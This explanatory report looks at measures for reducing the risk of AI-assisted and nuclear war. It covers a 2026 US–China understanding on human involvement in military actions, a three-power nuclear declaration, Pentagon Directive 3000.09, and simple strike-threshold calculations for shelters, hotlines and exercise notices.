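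Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or only to a general principle that Bessent then made more specific. Trump's account suggests the agreement was unfinished. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no content or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Even so, his position had changed since September, when he wrote before an earlier meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

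Nobody has published a definition of a "major military action" either. A missile salvo against a fleet would surely count. Jamming a satellite, breaking into a command network or shooting down one drone might not, yet a flash war could begin with small actions like these. The rule also doesn't specify who must be involved or how much that person must check. The strike on the school in Minab and the planned boarding of the Chinese ship would both have complied, because people approved them.

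Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

### The declaration with Putin

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration that doesn't mention AI. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full English text. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and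 preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The three governments agree on the declaration's wording much more closely than Washington and Beijing agree on the AI understanding. The Russian text in Interfax's *Декларация глав России, Китая и США* (2026) contains the same commitments, and Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) reports that the published versions differ mainly in the order of the names. But the leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent did mention a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to A News.

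The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan, who used it in 1984 and repeated it with the Soviet Union the following year. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain adopted it together in January 2022. Their statement, which TASS published in Russian as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*, went further than the 2026 declaration by saying that the five did not aim their nuclear weapons at one another and intended to maintain and strengthen their safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on heightened alert.

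### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets rules for weapons that choose targets. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement when deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, so the directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or very large missile attacks are exempt from these reviews.

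The directive covers weapons but not software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve. A deputy secretary can waive the directive's reviews in cases of urgent military need. Since the directive is policy rather than law, the board that Hegseth created in January 2026 to remove barriers could presumably waive other parts of it.

In 2023 the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it promise to test their systems, train staff to guard against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The February version also called for human control over actions that inform a decision on nuclear use, but the final version in November dropped this. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024,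 but China and Russia had not.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty on conventional arms whose members decide by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China can each block an agreement. A group of government experts was due to report to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Earlier that month, Secretary-General António Guterres called such weapons politically unacceptable and demanded a ban, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

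In these talks, the United States and Russia have argued that the existing laws of war are enough. China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons that operate without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would still allow a drone that picks its own targets if a commander can recall it.

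### Comparing the measures

A useful measure lowers the value of striking first (F), raises the value of being struck first (S), or lowers the estimated risk of attack (p), or at least helps people notice that that estimate is wrong.

| Measure | What it changes | Can the other side check it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Neither F nor S; may leave time to catch an error | No | Biden and Xi agreed to it in 2024 |
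| Human involvement in "major military actions" | Neither F nor S; may leave time to catch an error | No published method | Bessent described it; no joint text |
| Three-power declaration | p slightly, if leaders believe it | No | Issued on 19 November 2026; no date for the dialogue |
| Directive 3000.09 | The risk of errors by weapons | The text, but not how commanders apply it | US policy, revised in 2023 |
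| 2023 political declaration | The risk of errors, including automation bias | Hardly | Voluntary; launched without China or Russia |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | The risk of errors and of a flash war | Hardly, because software can change | No treaty in force |
| Hardening, repair, dispersal and submarines | Lowers the opponent's F and raises the owner's S | Shelters easily, hidden forces only roughly | National programmes |
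| Hotlines and notice of exercises | p | Largely | Several older agreements; US–China AI channel agreed in September 2026 |
| Agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | p after an incident | Partly | A proposal |
| Restraint in searching for nuclear forces | Lowers the searcher's F and raises the other side's S | Hardly | No agreement |

### The value of a promise

Requiring human approval does not change what a navy gains by sinking an enemy fleet or what it loses if the enemy fires first. It helps only when the person catches errors. Suppose a crisis produces ten false reports, each of which would start a war if somebody acted on it. If reviewers catch each one 90 per cent of the time, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If they catch each one 99 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The quality of the check therefore matters much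 more than the presence of a person. A promise never to strike on the basis of a single AI-generated report would be more useful than a promise that a human will be "involved".

A promise of human control could also lower p if the other side believed it, because a rival would have less reason to fear an attack by a faulty machine. But hidden software is very difficult to inspect. An engineer may need only minutes to remove an approval step from a program, whereas rebuilding a destroyed missile force takes years. An inspector who watched an officer approve each shot one day could not be sure that approval would still be required the next. Neither government would hand over the code, because it would reveal what the software can find and how to fool it. Hardware gives some clues, since a drone with no data link cannot receive approval before it attacks.

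Both sides also have a reason to cheat. Liao said the Chinese armed forces want AI so they can act faster than their adversaries, and an American commander who believed this would be reluctant to wait. If a rule requiring human approval also slowed a fleet's defences, and this lowered S from −100 to −120 while F stayed at −40, the strike threshold would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. A sensible rule would therefore apply to attacks and exempt defence against missiles already in the air. It would also need to define defence strictly, so that captains could not use the exemption against aircraft that have not fired.

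### Forces that can survive a first strike

Shelters, fast runway repair, dispersed aircraft and submarines at sea change the threshold directly. Suppose two countries both start with F at −40 and S at −100. One of them builds shelters, which improves its S to −70. Its opponent would now destroy less by striking first and face more return fire, so the opponent's F falls to −55. The first country's threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and its opponent's from 0.40 to 0.55. If both countries build shelters, both thresholds rise to 0.79. (Shelters also protect the aircraft of a country that strikes first, which would cancel part of this gain.)

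One country acting alone can make both sides less willing to strike by building concrete shelters. The opponent can count the shelters from space, so it doesn't have to trust the builder's word. The main drawbacks are the cost and the years of construction.

Measures that a country takes during a crisis are riskier, because they can look like preparation for war. An opponent that sees aircraft leaving their bases may be unable to tell whether they are scattering to avoid a strike or moving into position for one. Suppose a government puts the risk of attack at 5 per cent and believes its opponent would disperse its aircraft before 90 per cent of attacks. If the opponent disperses them in only 5 per cent of fortnights when no attack follows, seeing a dispersal raises the government's estimate to 49 per cent. If the opponent practises dispersal in half of those fortnights, the estimate rises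 only to 9 per cent. Routine practice makes a real dispersal less alarming, but it also gives the other side less warning of a real attack and is hard on crews.

Purely defensive equipment can cause alarm too. In May 2025 China and Russia objected to the forward deployment of both offensive and defensive weapons, and to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. They were defending their own interests, but interceptors that can stop only retaliation already weakened by a first strike do make striking first more attractive.

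### Hotlines, notices and incidents

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea, and in 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The United States and China have had a defence telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

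China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system of notifications. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the value of a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Xi also asked for regular contact between the two armed forces to prevent crises, according to DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. For a war over Taiwan, regular military contact would probably matter more than a general AI safety channel.

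A phone call can correct a false report only if the caller believes the answer. China's denial in the *Yinhe* case was true, but the dispute lasted until inspectors searched the ship.

Notice of exercises has a similar limit. Suppose again that a government puts the risk of attack at 5 per cent. Its opponent's missile units would leave their garrisons before 90 per cent of attacks, but they also leave for exercises in 20 per cent of peaceful fortnights. Without notices, seeing them leave raises the estimate to 19 per cent. If the opponent announces 95 per cent of its exercises but would also falsely announce half of its attack preparations as exercises, an announced movement raises the estimate only to 11 per cent, while an unannounced one raises it to 70 per cent.

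With a strike threshold of 0.15, announcing exercises would remove the reason to strike in most cases, but an exercise that a state forgot to announce would be more dangerous than before. Announcements can also be deceptive. Russia said in early 2022 that its troops in Belarus were taking part in an exercise, shortly before they invaded Ukraine.

The 1972 rules rely on commanders who signal to each other and keep their distance. Drones complicate this because the other side may not know whether a person ordered a drone's actions. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. Two drones that met with no crew nearby could do more damage within seconds. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. Such an agreement could set minimum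 distances between drones and require each government to report quickly when one of its own malfunctioned. A government could still claim that a deliberate attack was a malfunction, but the claim would be harder to repeat after another attack.

### Restraint in the search for nuclear forces

The United States could promise not to track Chinese or Russian nuclear launchers continuously. If it kept the promise, its F would fall, and China or Russia would lose fewer weapons to an American first strike. China and Russia would probably welcome this limit, since they objected in their May 2025 statement to American plans to disable missiles before launch. They might be less willing to accept the same limit on their own satellites.

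American planners would have to give up some ability to reduce the damage from a nuclear war, and Chinese planners could not tell whether they had done so, because the radar satellite used to find nuclear launchers is also used to find the conventional missiles that threaten Okinawa. The two uses differ in what analysts or software do with the images. The promise would be as hard to check and as easy to reverse as the five powers' statement in 2022 that they did not aim their nuclear weapons at one another.

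Limits on movement are easier to observe. A navy could agree to keep its submarine-hunting ships and aircraft out of a defined area near the other side's missile submarines, whose crews would detect some violations. China could also base its nuclear and conventional DF-26 missiles separately, so that an American commander could attack one kind without threatening the other. But China would then have to reveal where some of its nuclear missiles are, which a government that fears an AI-assisted search is unlikely to accept.
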